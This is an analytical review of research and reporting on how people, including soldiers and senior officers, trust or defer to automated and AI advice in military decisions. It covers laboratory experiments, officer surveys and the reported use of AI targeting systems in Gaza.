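The Australian study had no human adviser, but psychologists had compared human and automated aids in military tasks more than twenty years earlier. In those experiments, students expected a machine to be far more accurate than a person but then used it less. Experiments published in 2024 seem to show the opposite. Participants in a simulated drone mission usually gave up their own judgment when a robot randomly disagreed with them. Both results can be true because the tasks were so different.

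### Searching for a camouflaged soldier

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University ran the early experiments with colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the task. Students looked at about 200 photographs of the land around Fort Sill, an army base, and said whether each one contained a soldier. About half did, in varying degrees of camouflage, and each photograph appeared for about three quarters of a second. Some students had help from a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a computer routine that scanned the photograph for signs of a human being. Other students had the previous participant as their aid.

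Before starting, students predicted how many errors their aid would make in 200 photographs. Although the researchers had told everyone that the aid was not perfect, students expected only about 14 errors from the machine, compared with 46 from the human. This is equivalent to expecting the machine to be right about 93% of the time and the human 77%.

In one series of experiments, students gave their own answer to each photograph before they saw the machine's. At the end, some learned how many errors they and the machine had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the machine's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, where each correct answer earned a 50-cent cafeteria coupon. Even among students who knew the machine had done far better, 81% chose their own answers.

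Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues directly compared automated and human aids in three experiments with nearly 275 students, published in *Human Factors* in 2002. Students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires, but were more likely to under-use the automated aids when making decisions.

The coupon choice is an imperfect measure of distrust because so little money was involved. If a student had been right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, choosing the machine would have earned an extra 50 cents on average. Some students may have given that up for the satisfaction of earning their own reward. Asked for their reasons in one experiment, 24 of 55 students with a human aid mentioned a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with 9 of 54 with a machine. That motive should have turned students away from human aids more than from machines, so it cannot explain why they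 under-used the machines more.

Students behaved differently in another experiment, where they saw the machine's answer before giving their own. On a scale derived from signal detection theory, their error rate was 0.27 when the machine was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. This difference mainly shows that the machine influenced people, although Dzindolet and colleagues interpret it as over-reliance. Anyone who gives a useful aid some weight will make more errors when the aid is wrong. More worryingly, students relied no more on a machine that was right 90% of the time than on one that was right 60%. This experiment had no human aid for comparison, and the researchers expected people to use a human's answers as a mental shortcut in the same way.

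### The expectation of machine perfection

The 2002 article proposes that students praised the machine and then neglected it because they held a "perfect automation" schema, a prior belief that machines hardly ever fail. Suppose a machine and a human aid each make 30 errors in 200 photographs. That is twice as many errors as students expected from the machine but about a third fewer than they expected from the human, so the same record would lower their trust in the machine and raise their trust in the human.

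*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) followed up with three more studies using the same soldier-finding task. Students initially considered the machine trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and use, even when they were unwarranted. The source data that closed the gap between AI and human intelligence in the Israeli experiments could have had the same effect.

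Later research supports part of the theory. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people abandoned an algorithmic forecaster more readily than a human one after seeing both make identical errors, even though the algorithm was more accurate. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) introduced a questionnaire that separates high expectations of machines from all-or-nothing thinking, the belief that a machine either works or does not. Only all-or-nothing thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after errors, so high expectations may not be the cause.

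Some of this extra loss of trust may be reasonable, because a single error can reveal more about a machine than about a person. Software that overlooks a soldier in plain view may do so whenever a similar picture appears, whereas a person who overlooks one soldier may well spot the next. The Patriot system's misclassification of aircraft was a recurring fault of this kind. Rejecting the machine would still be a mistake if its full record was better than the person's.

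People also penalize machine errors less consistently than the early experiments suggested. According to *The guarded engagement loop* (2026), reactions vary with the task, the user's expertise and whether the user can check the output. *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making* (2024) predicts that when a lasting shift in the data makes forecasts wrong, people will lose trust in human experts more sharply than in AI, because they see AI as less prone to emotion and bias.

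The finding that people under-use accurate machines has held up well. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants did worse than they would have by combining its answers with their own in the statistically best way. The evidence is mixed on whether showing people a machine's good record helps. Dzindolet and colleagues reduced under-use by giving students feedback on the machine's superior performance, but a review, *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), cites research in which such evidence did little to overcome resistance.

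According to the theory, a machine's errors can reduce trust in it only if people notice the errors, and in targeting, officers often do not learn whether a target was genuine. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) reports that people who have not yet seen how a machine behaves commonly assume it is perfect. An officer who never hears about the system's mistakes could keep that assumption for years.

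### Choosing a convoy route

Each student in the soldier-finding task had only one aid. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 participants a human aid and an automated map at the same time and had them choose a route for a military convoy. The human explicitly recommended a route. The scenarios had a low, moderate or high risk of attack. When the risk was higher, participants followed the human less, which suggests that they relied more on the map, but they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source.

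This seems to contradict the Israeli experiments, in which the preference for human intelligence was strongest when expected collateral damage was high. But a convoy leader is trying to protect the convoy, while an officer approving a strike is deciding how much danger to impose on civilians.

*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) questions whether the human aid's recommendations were consistent across scenarios. If the recommendations were less convincing in the high-risk scenario, participants may have been reacting to the advice itself. The result could also be imprecise because the study had only 40 participants.

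In their own version of the task, 126 students each chose one of three routes. The map showed where roadside bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active, and so favoured one route without naming it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another route based on separate information. Students who felt the situation was riskier reported more trust in the officer, while perceived risk made no difference to their trust in the map.

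The two studies contradict each other less directly than Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn suggest. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded which route people chose. Students in the later study rated how risky the situation felt and how much they trusted each source only after they had chosen, so those who had followed the officer may have rated him more highly to justify their choice. Students who found the task more demanding reported less trust in the map. By contrast, in an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, described in the 2001 army report, people over-relied on automation only when they had two other tasks to do by hand.

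The map is also a poor stand-in for AI target intelligence, because anyone could look at it and count the bombs, whereas the officer's information was hidden. People who chose the map's route may have preferred visible evidence to somebody's word. A military decision-maker could show the same preference by favoring a human analyst who supplies evidence over software that supplies only a conclusion.

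*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces on this task. The soldiers were significantly more likely to choose the third route, which neither source had recommended. They also saw less risk in the situation and found the task less demanding. Like the West Point cadets, they seem to have been more independent of advice in general. Their choice was not necessarily better, because the map showed more danger on the third route than on the one it recommended.

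Civilians, too, can under-use both automated and human advice. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person (*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*). Participants heavily under-used both.

### Random disagreement from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in two experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations and decided at each whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

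At each destination, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Every picture carried a symbol, a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, then disagreed in half of the trials and agreed in the rest, whether or not the participant was right. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire, without learning the correct answer.

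| Result | Students in the laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| First judgment correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their judgment when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Judgment correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decision to fire or withdraw went against their first judgment when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, participants changed their answers only 1% to 2% of the time, so the reversals were a response to its disagreement and not a result of general carelessness. UC Merced's news item, *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, describes a fall in correct choices from about 70% to about 50%, but that applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials in the laboratory, final accuracy would have been about 63%.

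If first judgments were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the laboratory figures imply that students abandoned about 53% of their correct judgments and 72% of their incorrect ones, so they kept some ability to tell when they were right. The same calculation for the online participants gives 70% and 62%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statistical model, in which people kept correct judgments more often than incorrect ones.

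In both experiments, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold back. If that were true of officers, they would be more likely to follow a faulty system's advice to call off a justified strike than its advice to carry out an unjustified one.

The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people reversed their judgments. In the laboratory, half the students faced a life-sized humanoid robot and half saw it projected on a screen, and their reversal rates did not differ significantly. Online participants reversed their judgments in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a plain machine that spoke in the same way, and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box. Conversation seems to have raised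 an already high rate by about 3 percentage points.

Other research suggests the effect of a human-like manner depends on the situation. *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (Georgia Tech, 2025) reports that people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) report that people tend to judge an expressive robot's mistake as a social offence and a motionless robot's as a malfunction. Holbrook's participants never found out about mistakes, so they could not react to them in either way.

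### A machine's opinion or any second opinion

Because every adviser in these experiments was a machine, the high reversal rate cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a robot or would have deferred to anyone who claimed to have seen the symbol. Holbrook and colleagues write that uncertain people commonly change their minds when somebody disagrees. If people had also reversed their decisions in 60% of disagreements with a human partner, the adviser being a machine would have had almost no effect, whereas if they had done so in 30%, people would have deferred to the machine twice as often as to the human.

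The researchers offer evidence that participants were not just being polite. People who considered the robot more intelligent reversed their judgments more often, and online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves. But people also defer more to humans they consider intelligent. The researchers could easily test whether the supposed source affects deference by telling half the participants in the text-box version that the answers came from another person and changing nothing else.

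A military field study, *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), compared robot and human advisers. It asked for moral judgments, whereas Holbrook's participants depended on the robot mainly for a fact. In written comments, participants in the field study often questioned whether the robot had any moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice. Comments may not match decisions, but these suggest that someone could accept an AI's claim that a building contains fighters and still reject its opinion on whether to bomb it.

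### Why participants reversed so often

The results of the aircraft and drone tasks differ less than the overall switching rates suggest. When advice contradicted their answers, civilians in the aircraft task switched nearly half the time, compared with 58% and 67% for participants in the drone task. West Point cadets switched much less often, at most 28% of the time.

The short display time probably explains part of the remaining gap. People could study the evidence for several seconds in the aircraft task, but in the drone task the symbol disappeared before they were asked about it, and the building itself contained no clue. Average confidence in first judgments was only about 55 out of 100. In the laboratory, it was 66 when people went on to resist the robot and 49 when they gave in. People give in less often when they can see a good answer for themselves. In a game described in *Perception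 is Only Real When Shared* (2022), players followed a humanoid robot's pointing only about 30% of the time when doing so meant passing up a visible best choice for a hidden one.

Short exposure cannot be the whole explanation, because Dzindolet's students saw each photograph for about as long and most still refused to rely on the machine. But those students chose only once, after 200 photographs, whether their own record or the machine's would earn them coupons, and some knew both records. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, had to decide one doubtful case at a time with no record to consult. Officers could likewise say firmly that they would not hand all their decisions to an AI, yet accept most of its individual proposals.

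The lack of feedback also protected the robot from the penalty for visible errors. Experiments summarised in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) revealed the true answer after each decision, and people then trusted accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. In the drone task, the only warning sign was how often the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from this that it was faulty, but the sign was weak. If a participant is right 72% of the time, a robot is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in

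(0.72 × 0.10) + (0.28 × 0.90) ≈ 32% of trials,

or about four in 12. Six or more disagreements would still occur by chance about one time in six. A participant with little confidence in their own memory had even less reason to blame the robot.

Repeated disagreement could also have worn people down. If a participant kept the original answer, the talking robots objected again just before the decision to fire. The repeated objections probably had only a minor influence, since the text-box machine made no spoken objections and produced almost as many reversals. Holbrook and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether participants resisted more as the disagreements accumulated.

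The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. They recommend repeating it with soldiers and police. A memory test is in some ways closer to targeting than the aircraft task is, because an officer reading a file often cannot check the central claim by looking. Unlike Holbrook's participants, however, an officer can ask for more evidence or postpone the decision.

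Holbrook and colleagues also propose making people think before they receive advice, or showing the advice only on request. Their results cast doubt on whether the first would be enough, since every participant had committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before receiving the advice. General warnings may not help much either. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), telling people to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice improved performance in only one of four experiments.

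## US officers and what makes them trust AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust various imaginary AI systems. These officers were much further along in their careers than the American and Australian cadets, and the US military will draw its generals and admirals from their ranks. Their answers show which features of AI officers care about, but they are weak evidence about deference because the officers received no advice and the survey included no human analyst for comparison.

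### Nine features at once

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey experiment that varies several features of an option at once to estimate how much each one matters. Officers imagined US Army forces adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equally strong adversary. Each officer read descriptions of nine such technologies, one at a time, and rated their trust in each from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Each description listed nine features, which a computer picked at random.

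The table shows two systems that an officer could have seen. They differ in six ways, so one officer's ratings of them could not show which feature mattered. Across hundreds of ratings, however, systems with maximum precision have much the same mix of other features as systems with moderate precision, so a clear difference in average trust between the two groups can be attributed to precision. The last column gives Lushenko's estimates, with the ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

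| Feature | System A | System B | Estimated difference in trust (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Air | Air | 0 |
| Purpose | Strikes | Intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Precision | Moderate | Maximum | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full | Shared between human and machine | +0.09 |
| Civilians killed | Highest level | 0–2 | +0.31 |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the mission | High | Medium | −0.05 |
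| Regulation | None | International | +0.09 |
| Also used by | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | 0 |

Together, these differences should lead officers to rate System B about 0.62 higher, or 2.5 points on the original five-point scale, with half of that coming from civilian deaths. The sum is approximate because some features interact. For example, full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes.

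The sample was small, with nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko (2024) in *Trust but verify*. That article, which West Point's Modern War Institute published first, presents the experiment as a study of AI-enhanced weapons on the battlefield, while the 2026 article presents it as a study of strategic decisions in the war room. The two articles almost certainly describe the same experiment and should not count as separate findings, since the month, the colleges, the nine features and some of the officers' comments match.

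The battlefield description fits better because officers read about a technology on the ground, in the air or in space that might carry out strikes, and the scenario did not mention leaders debating strategy. Lushenko argues that officers probably judge AI by similar factors at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees rerun the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Neither description quite covers a decision-support system (DSS) that nominates targets for a commander to approve.

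### What raised and lowered trust

Officers trusted AI more when it shared control with a human, averaging 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for full autonomy. They trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones too. Average trust was 0.70 at maximum precision and 0.59 at moderate precision. One officer wanted strike systems with no accountable human to be more than 95% accurate.

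The officers' average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lushenko stresses international regulation. The officers apparently wanted some oversight and cared less about who provided it. Their trust did not clearly change with the platform, or when they were told that China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

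Some of the smaller effects, such as the slightly higher trust in AI used to protect troops, may be flukes. Lushenko treats a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time, a looser threshold than the usual 5%. The experiment compares at least 22 feature values with a baseline, so about two would pass that threshold even if no feature mattered. The effects of civilian deaths, maximum precision and full autonomy are far too strong to be explained this way.

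The officers' ratings were milder than the description in *Trust but verify*, which says they questioned the merits of working with AI. Average trust was around 0.65 whatever the platform, or about 3.6 on the five-point scale, between neutral and trusting. It fell below the midpoint, to 0.47, for the systems that killed the most civilians. These averages depend heavily on which features Lushenko put in the lists, so they do not show how much officers trusted any real system.

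A bigger problem is that officers gave their ratings after learning how many civilians the system had killed, how many soldiers it had saved and how much it had helped the mission. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but these officers already knew how it had performed, so their ratings are closer to approval of the outcome. A commander with a target file has only an estimate of the harm and has to decide whether to believe it.

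The experiment also cannot separate distrust of AI from dislike of the outcome. An officer who gives a low rating to an AI system that kills hundreds of civilians would presumably think no better of a crewed bomber that did the same. The Israeli experiments included human intelligence officers for comparison. To separate the two, Lushenko's survey would need versions of the same scenarios without AI.

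### Support without trust

The claim that officers support AI they do not trust comes from a different experiment, which Lushenko ran at the same two colleges in the same month. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes five groups. Four read about AI that differed in decision level (tactical or strategic) and oversight (human or machine). The fifth, a baseline group, read about AI without these details. Everyone then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

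Officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower and their support 18.3% lower than in the baseline group. When a human oversaw the strategic AI, trust was 10.5% lower than in the baseline group.

The gap between trust and support appeared mainly in the group that read about tactical AI under machine oversight, where officers supported the AI significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this use of AI "minotaur warfare" because the machine directs the humans who fight, as a minotaur's bull head directs its human body. But a commander who approves or rejects targets proposed by a DSS is using tactical AI under human oversight, which a separate group read about. The finding is therefore less relevant to current targeting than it first appears.

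Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare they would not prefer. Lushenko goes further in a later podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders describe AI as game-changing. This is plausible, but the published account of the experiment reports no measure of such pressure. An officer could also decide, without pressure, that an unreliable system is worth having if the alternative is to be slower than the enemy.

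Some of the officers' other answers fit this second explanation. Those who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forces the United States to follow tended to trust it more. This seems to conflict with the conjoint, in which naming China or Russia as a user made no difference. However, the five-group experiment found a correlation between two of the officers' opinions, and a general enthusiasm for technology could produce both. The conjoint randomly assigned the country each officer read about, so it is better evidence that a rival's use of a system does not itself raise trust.

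The experiment found a gap between two attitudes, but it did not measure whether officers rely on AI. Support for buying a system is an opinion, and an officer can hold it without having followed the system's advice on any particular target.

### What senior officers add to studies of cadets

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI in war. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as showing that cadets are optimistic about what AI could do but conservative about how it should be used and overseen. In the podcast, Lushenko adds that cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. If so, their trust depends partly on their training and could rise even if the systems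 do not improve.

In November 2023, Lushenko also gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. According to *Trust but verify*, the students trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. That combination is worrying in targeting, where a less accurate system misidentifies more people, though being willing to work with such a system does not mean accepting each of its errors.

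Sparrow points out in the podcast that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. We therefore cannot judge from younger officers' familiarity with technology whether they or older officers have the wiser attitude.

Senior officers are closer than cadets to the people who approve strikes. Lushenko describes those in the 2023 samples as experts in targeting, many of whom had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. Most of the officers in the conjoint study were between 36 and 55. Even cadets who identify aircraft well lack these officers' experience, which includes seeing intelligence turn out to be wrong. The officers will also have some say in which systems the forces buy and how units train with them.

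But Lushenko tested only the senior officers' opinions, while Kahn and colleagues observed what cadets did with advice. These studies don't show whether a colonel would resist a wrong recommendation better than a cadet. Long experience might help a colonel spot a poorly supported recommendation. The colonel might also have learned to rely on the staff's work, since a senior commander cannot redo it. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with mid- and late-career officers, and the war colleges would be an obvious place to run them.

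### Why a trust rating is weak evidence about deference

Researchers can measure reliance without asking anyone about trust. One measure in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) is the weight of advice, or how far people move from their first estimate towards the estimate they receive. Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill 10 civilians, a DSS estimates 4, and the officer settles on 7. The weight of advice is

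(7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5.

The officer has moved halfway to the machine's figure, and might do so after rating the machine 2 out of 5 for trust.

An officer might follow a system without trusting it, most directly because of an order. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to the leaders who wrote the procedures, not to automation bias in the individual. Tempo also pushes officers to follow the system, since rejecting every doubtful file could halt a fast operation.

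Shared blame can also make it easier for people to follow a system they distrust. Officers in the conjoint experiment who favoured congressional approval for military AI tended to trust the technology more, although the evidence for this is weak. Lushenko suggests that such approval may help shield commanders when something goes wrong.

*Whether to trust* (2024) notes that people may also trust a system but not act on its advice, because they lack control over what happens next or fear how others will judge them. An officer who trusts a DSS may also have to wait for a second source because the rules of engagement require one. But the paper also suggests that the link between stated trust and action may be strongest with complex automation in novel situations, a description that fits a new targeting system fairly well.

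Experiments have found only a loose connection between how much people say they trust automation and how much they rely on it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, researchers gradually made an automated aid more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. People depended on it more as it improved and less as it got worse. But their stated trust did not change in either group, so the questionnaires alone would have suggested that they had not noticed.

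Attitudes to AI also did not predict who followed the AI's wrong advice in the aircraft task, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link. If the published coefficient is per standard deviation of the trust score, as it appears to be, a person one standard deviation more trusting could have had anything from 14% lower to 35% higher odds of following wrong advice. The trust questions concerned AI in general. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that a person's general readiness to trust also did not predict reliance in earlier research. It hypothesizes that trust in a particular assistant, reported just before a decision, does predict whether people switch when the assistant disagrees with them.

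Lushenko's ratings fall between these two kinds of question. They concern a specific system, but one the officer has never used and will never see again. A better test would be to have officers work with a DSS for an hour, ask them how much they trust it, and then include some wrong recommendations. If officers who gave it high ratings accepted more of the wrong recommendations, the ratings would be useful as a warning sign.

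However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people might highly trust a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. An officer who already suspects that a building is a target may therefore check the system's reasoning less carefully when it recommends a strike. Experiments that measure only whether people change their answers would miss this, because the officer's answer stays the same.

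### Attitudes from before the war with Iran

When Lushenko surveyed the war colleges in October 2023, probably few American officers had used AI targeting software in a major war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that US Central Command's commander confirmed that by 2026 the command was using AI against Iran, with humans making the final decisions on strikes. Some of the officers surveyed in 2023 may since have worked with such systems or commanded people who did.

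Officers' views can change considerably in two years, even without a war. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, asking among other things whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, opinion had shifted markedly. Most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, partly on the grounds that limits would give an adversary the advantage. Different officers took the course each time, so some of the change may reflect differences between the groups.

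Using AI in war could raise or lower American officers' trust in it. Lushenko cites research in which users' high initial trust in AI declines as they see it make errors. But officers who seldom learn of a targeting system's errors would still see its speed every day, so their trust could grow for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

Officers' ranking of features in the conjoint has probably changed less since the 2023 surveys than their levels of trust. Concern about civilian deaths comes from law and training that long predate AI, and a few months of using new software are unlikely to remove it. But a DSS in daily use does not display the civilian deaths it will cause, so officers have to infer its precision and likely harm from the files it produces. The surveys did not test how well they do that.

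## Israeli targeting in Gaza: testimony and denials

Israeli officers who used AI targeting systems in Gaza after October 2023 have described approving strikes on people they had barely checked. Their accounts are a major reason people believe that soldiers defer to AI, and they seem to contradict experiments in which Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence. But the most quoted details come from one officer, the Israeli military denies much of what the officers describe, and officers can approve strikes quickly for reasons other than trust in a machine.

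### How the Gospel and Lavender propose targets

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender proposes people, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes the Gospel as machine-learning software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

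*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, explains how the second system works. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, which the air force often then bombed.

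### Six officers and a 20-second check

Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The number of officers supporting each main claim varies.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and served as a "stamp of approval" | One officer, "B." |
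| A sample check found Lavender right 90% of the time | B. and an unstated number of others |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, who gave different limits |

The Guardian received the same officers' testimony before publication, so its report is not independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the claims. Later accounts sometimes make the evidence sound broader than it is. For example, Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) attributes the 20-second limit to "some IDF soldiers", although only B. gave that figure.

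B. also expressed more trust in a "statistical mechanism", a remark that writers often cite as further evidence of deference. In the full quotation, B. was comparing the machine with a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so the remark doesn't show that B. trusted software more than human analysts in general.

The 20-second check was only meant to establish whether the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that Lavender had made a mistake if it marked a woman. B. could tell by listening to the person's voice. Somebody still had to examine the expected collateral damage before a strike. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. The check could not reveal that Lavender had marked the wrong man, so a more alert officer would have missed these errors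 too.

The reported error rate of one in ten is also uncertain. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 unaffiliated people. But B. said that officers lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets, and that the system then brought in police officers and civil defence workers. People with lower scores are presumably more often wrongly marked. If, for example, the error rate were 10% for 20,000 people with high scores and 30% for the other 17,000, the list would contain 7,100 errors.

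Less is known about the human check on the Gospel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One officer, quoted in the BDS Movement's *Everything is intentional*, said that a person would check the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". The quoted remark does not specify how long the checks took or what share of targets were rejected.

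### The military's reply and later reporting

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. The military said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected collateral damage of each strike. An intelligence official later told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

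The denial that Lavender makes predictions is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture, which Abraham obtained on video, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Three people familiar with Lavender also described its scores to the Washington Post. According to the AI Incident Database, the military had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

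The claim about independent examination is harder to assess, because the military described what its directives require and B. described what one officer did. Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts may be true. On this reading, the army designed the tools to help analysts, but officers under the strain of the first weeks used them to validate targets instead. Elliott also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

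The Washington Post's reporting supports parts of B.'s account but suggests practice varied. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. Yet vetting a target from either system could take from three minutes to five hours. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also reports a belief that procedures differed between sectors and commanders. Since the Post's sources are mostly anonymous too, outsiders cannot tell whether any had already spoken to Abraham.

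Humans have also reportedly rejected the software's proposals. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military cited by Elliott, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent back machine-proposed targets. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that an officer had noticed the software treating a list of school exam candidates as possible militants, a mistake that could have put about 1,000 students under suspicion. Review therefore worked in some cases, but these reports don't show how often it failed.

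Elliott tries to estimate the time available to review each target from the military's own announcements, which put the number of targets struck in the first 100 hours of the air campaign at 3,600, or about 36 an hour. Elliott assumes that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at once and doubts they could have reviewed that many targets diligently. On those figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is rushed but 50 times as long as B.'s check. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott relied too readily on unnamed sources.

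The dates also make this estimate weak evidence about deference to AI. According to Abraham's sources, the army gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, long after those 100 hours. The Washington Post reports that the first bombing drew on a target bank compiled over years, and that the military turned to the Gospel when the bank ran low. Officers were therefore approving strikes very quickly before they had to rely on targets newly generated by AI.

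### Intelligence without a label

Two former senior officials told the Washington Post that reports to Israeli leaders did not distinguish intelligence produced by AI from intelligence produced by human analysts. One said, "Everything was treated as the same", and doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew the difference. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the commanders reading the reports did not learn which findings were predictions. The officials were describing a debate that began years before the war, so their account may not apply to every wartime strike.

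Without labels showing which reports came from AI, these commanders could neither favour AI for seeming objective nor show the aversion to it found in the Israeli experiments. But they could still rely too much on AI reports without recognising them. Suppose they receive equal numbers of human reports that are right 95% of the time and AI reports that are right 80% of the time. If they learn from experience to expect 87.5% accuracy from every report, they will be correct on average, but will overestimate the accuracy of AI reports by 7.5 percentage points and underestimate that of human reports by the same amount. If the share of AI reports then grows, as it would when software produces targets faster, average accuracy will fall below the 87.5% they expect, and they will trust the reports too much overall.

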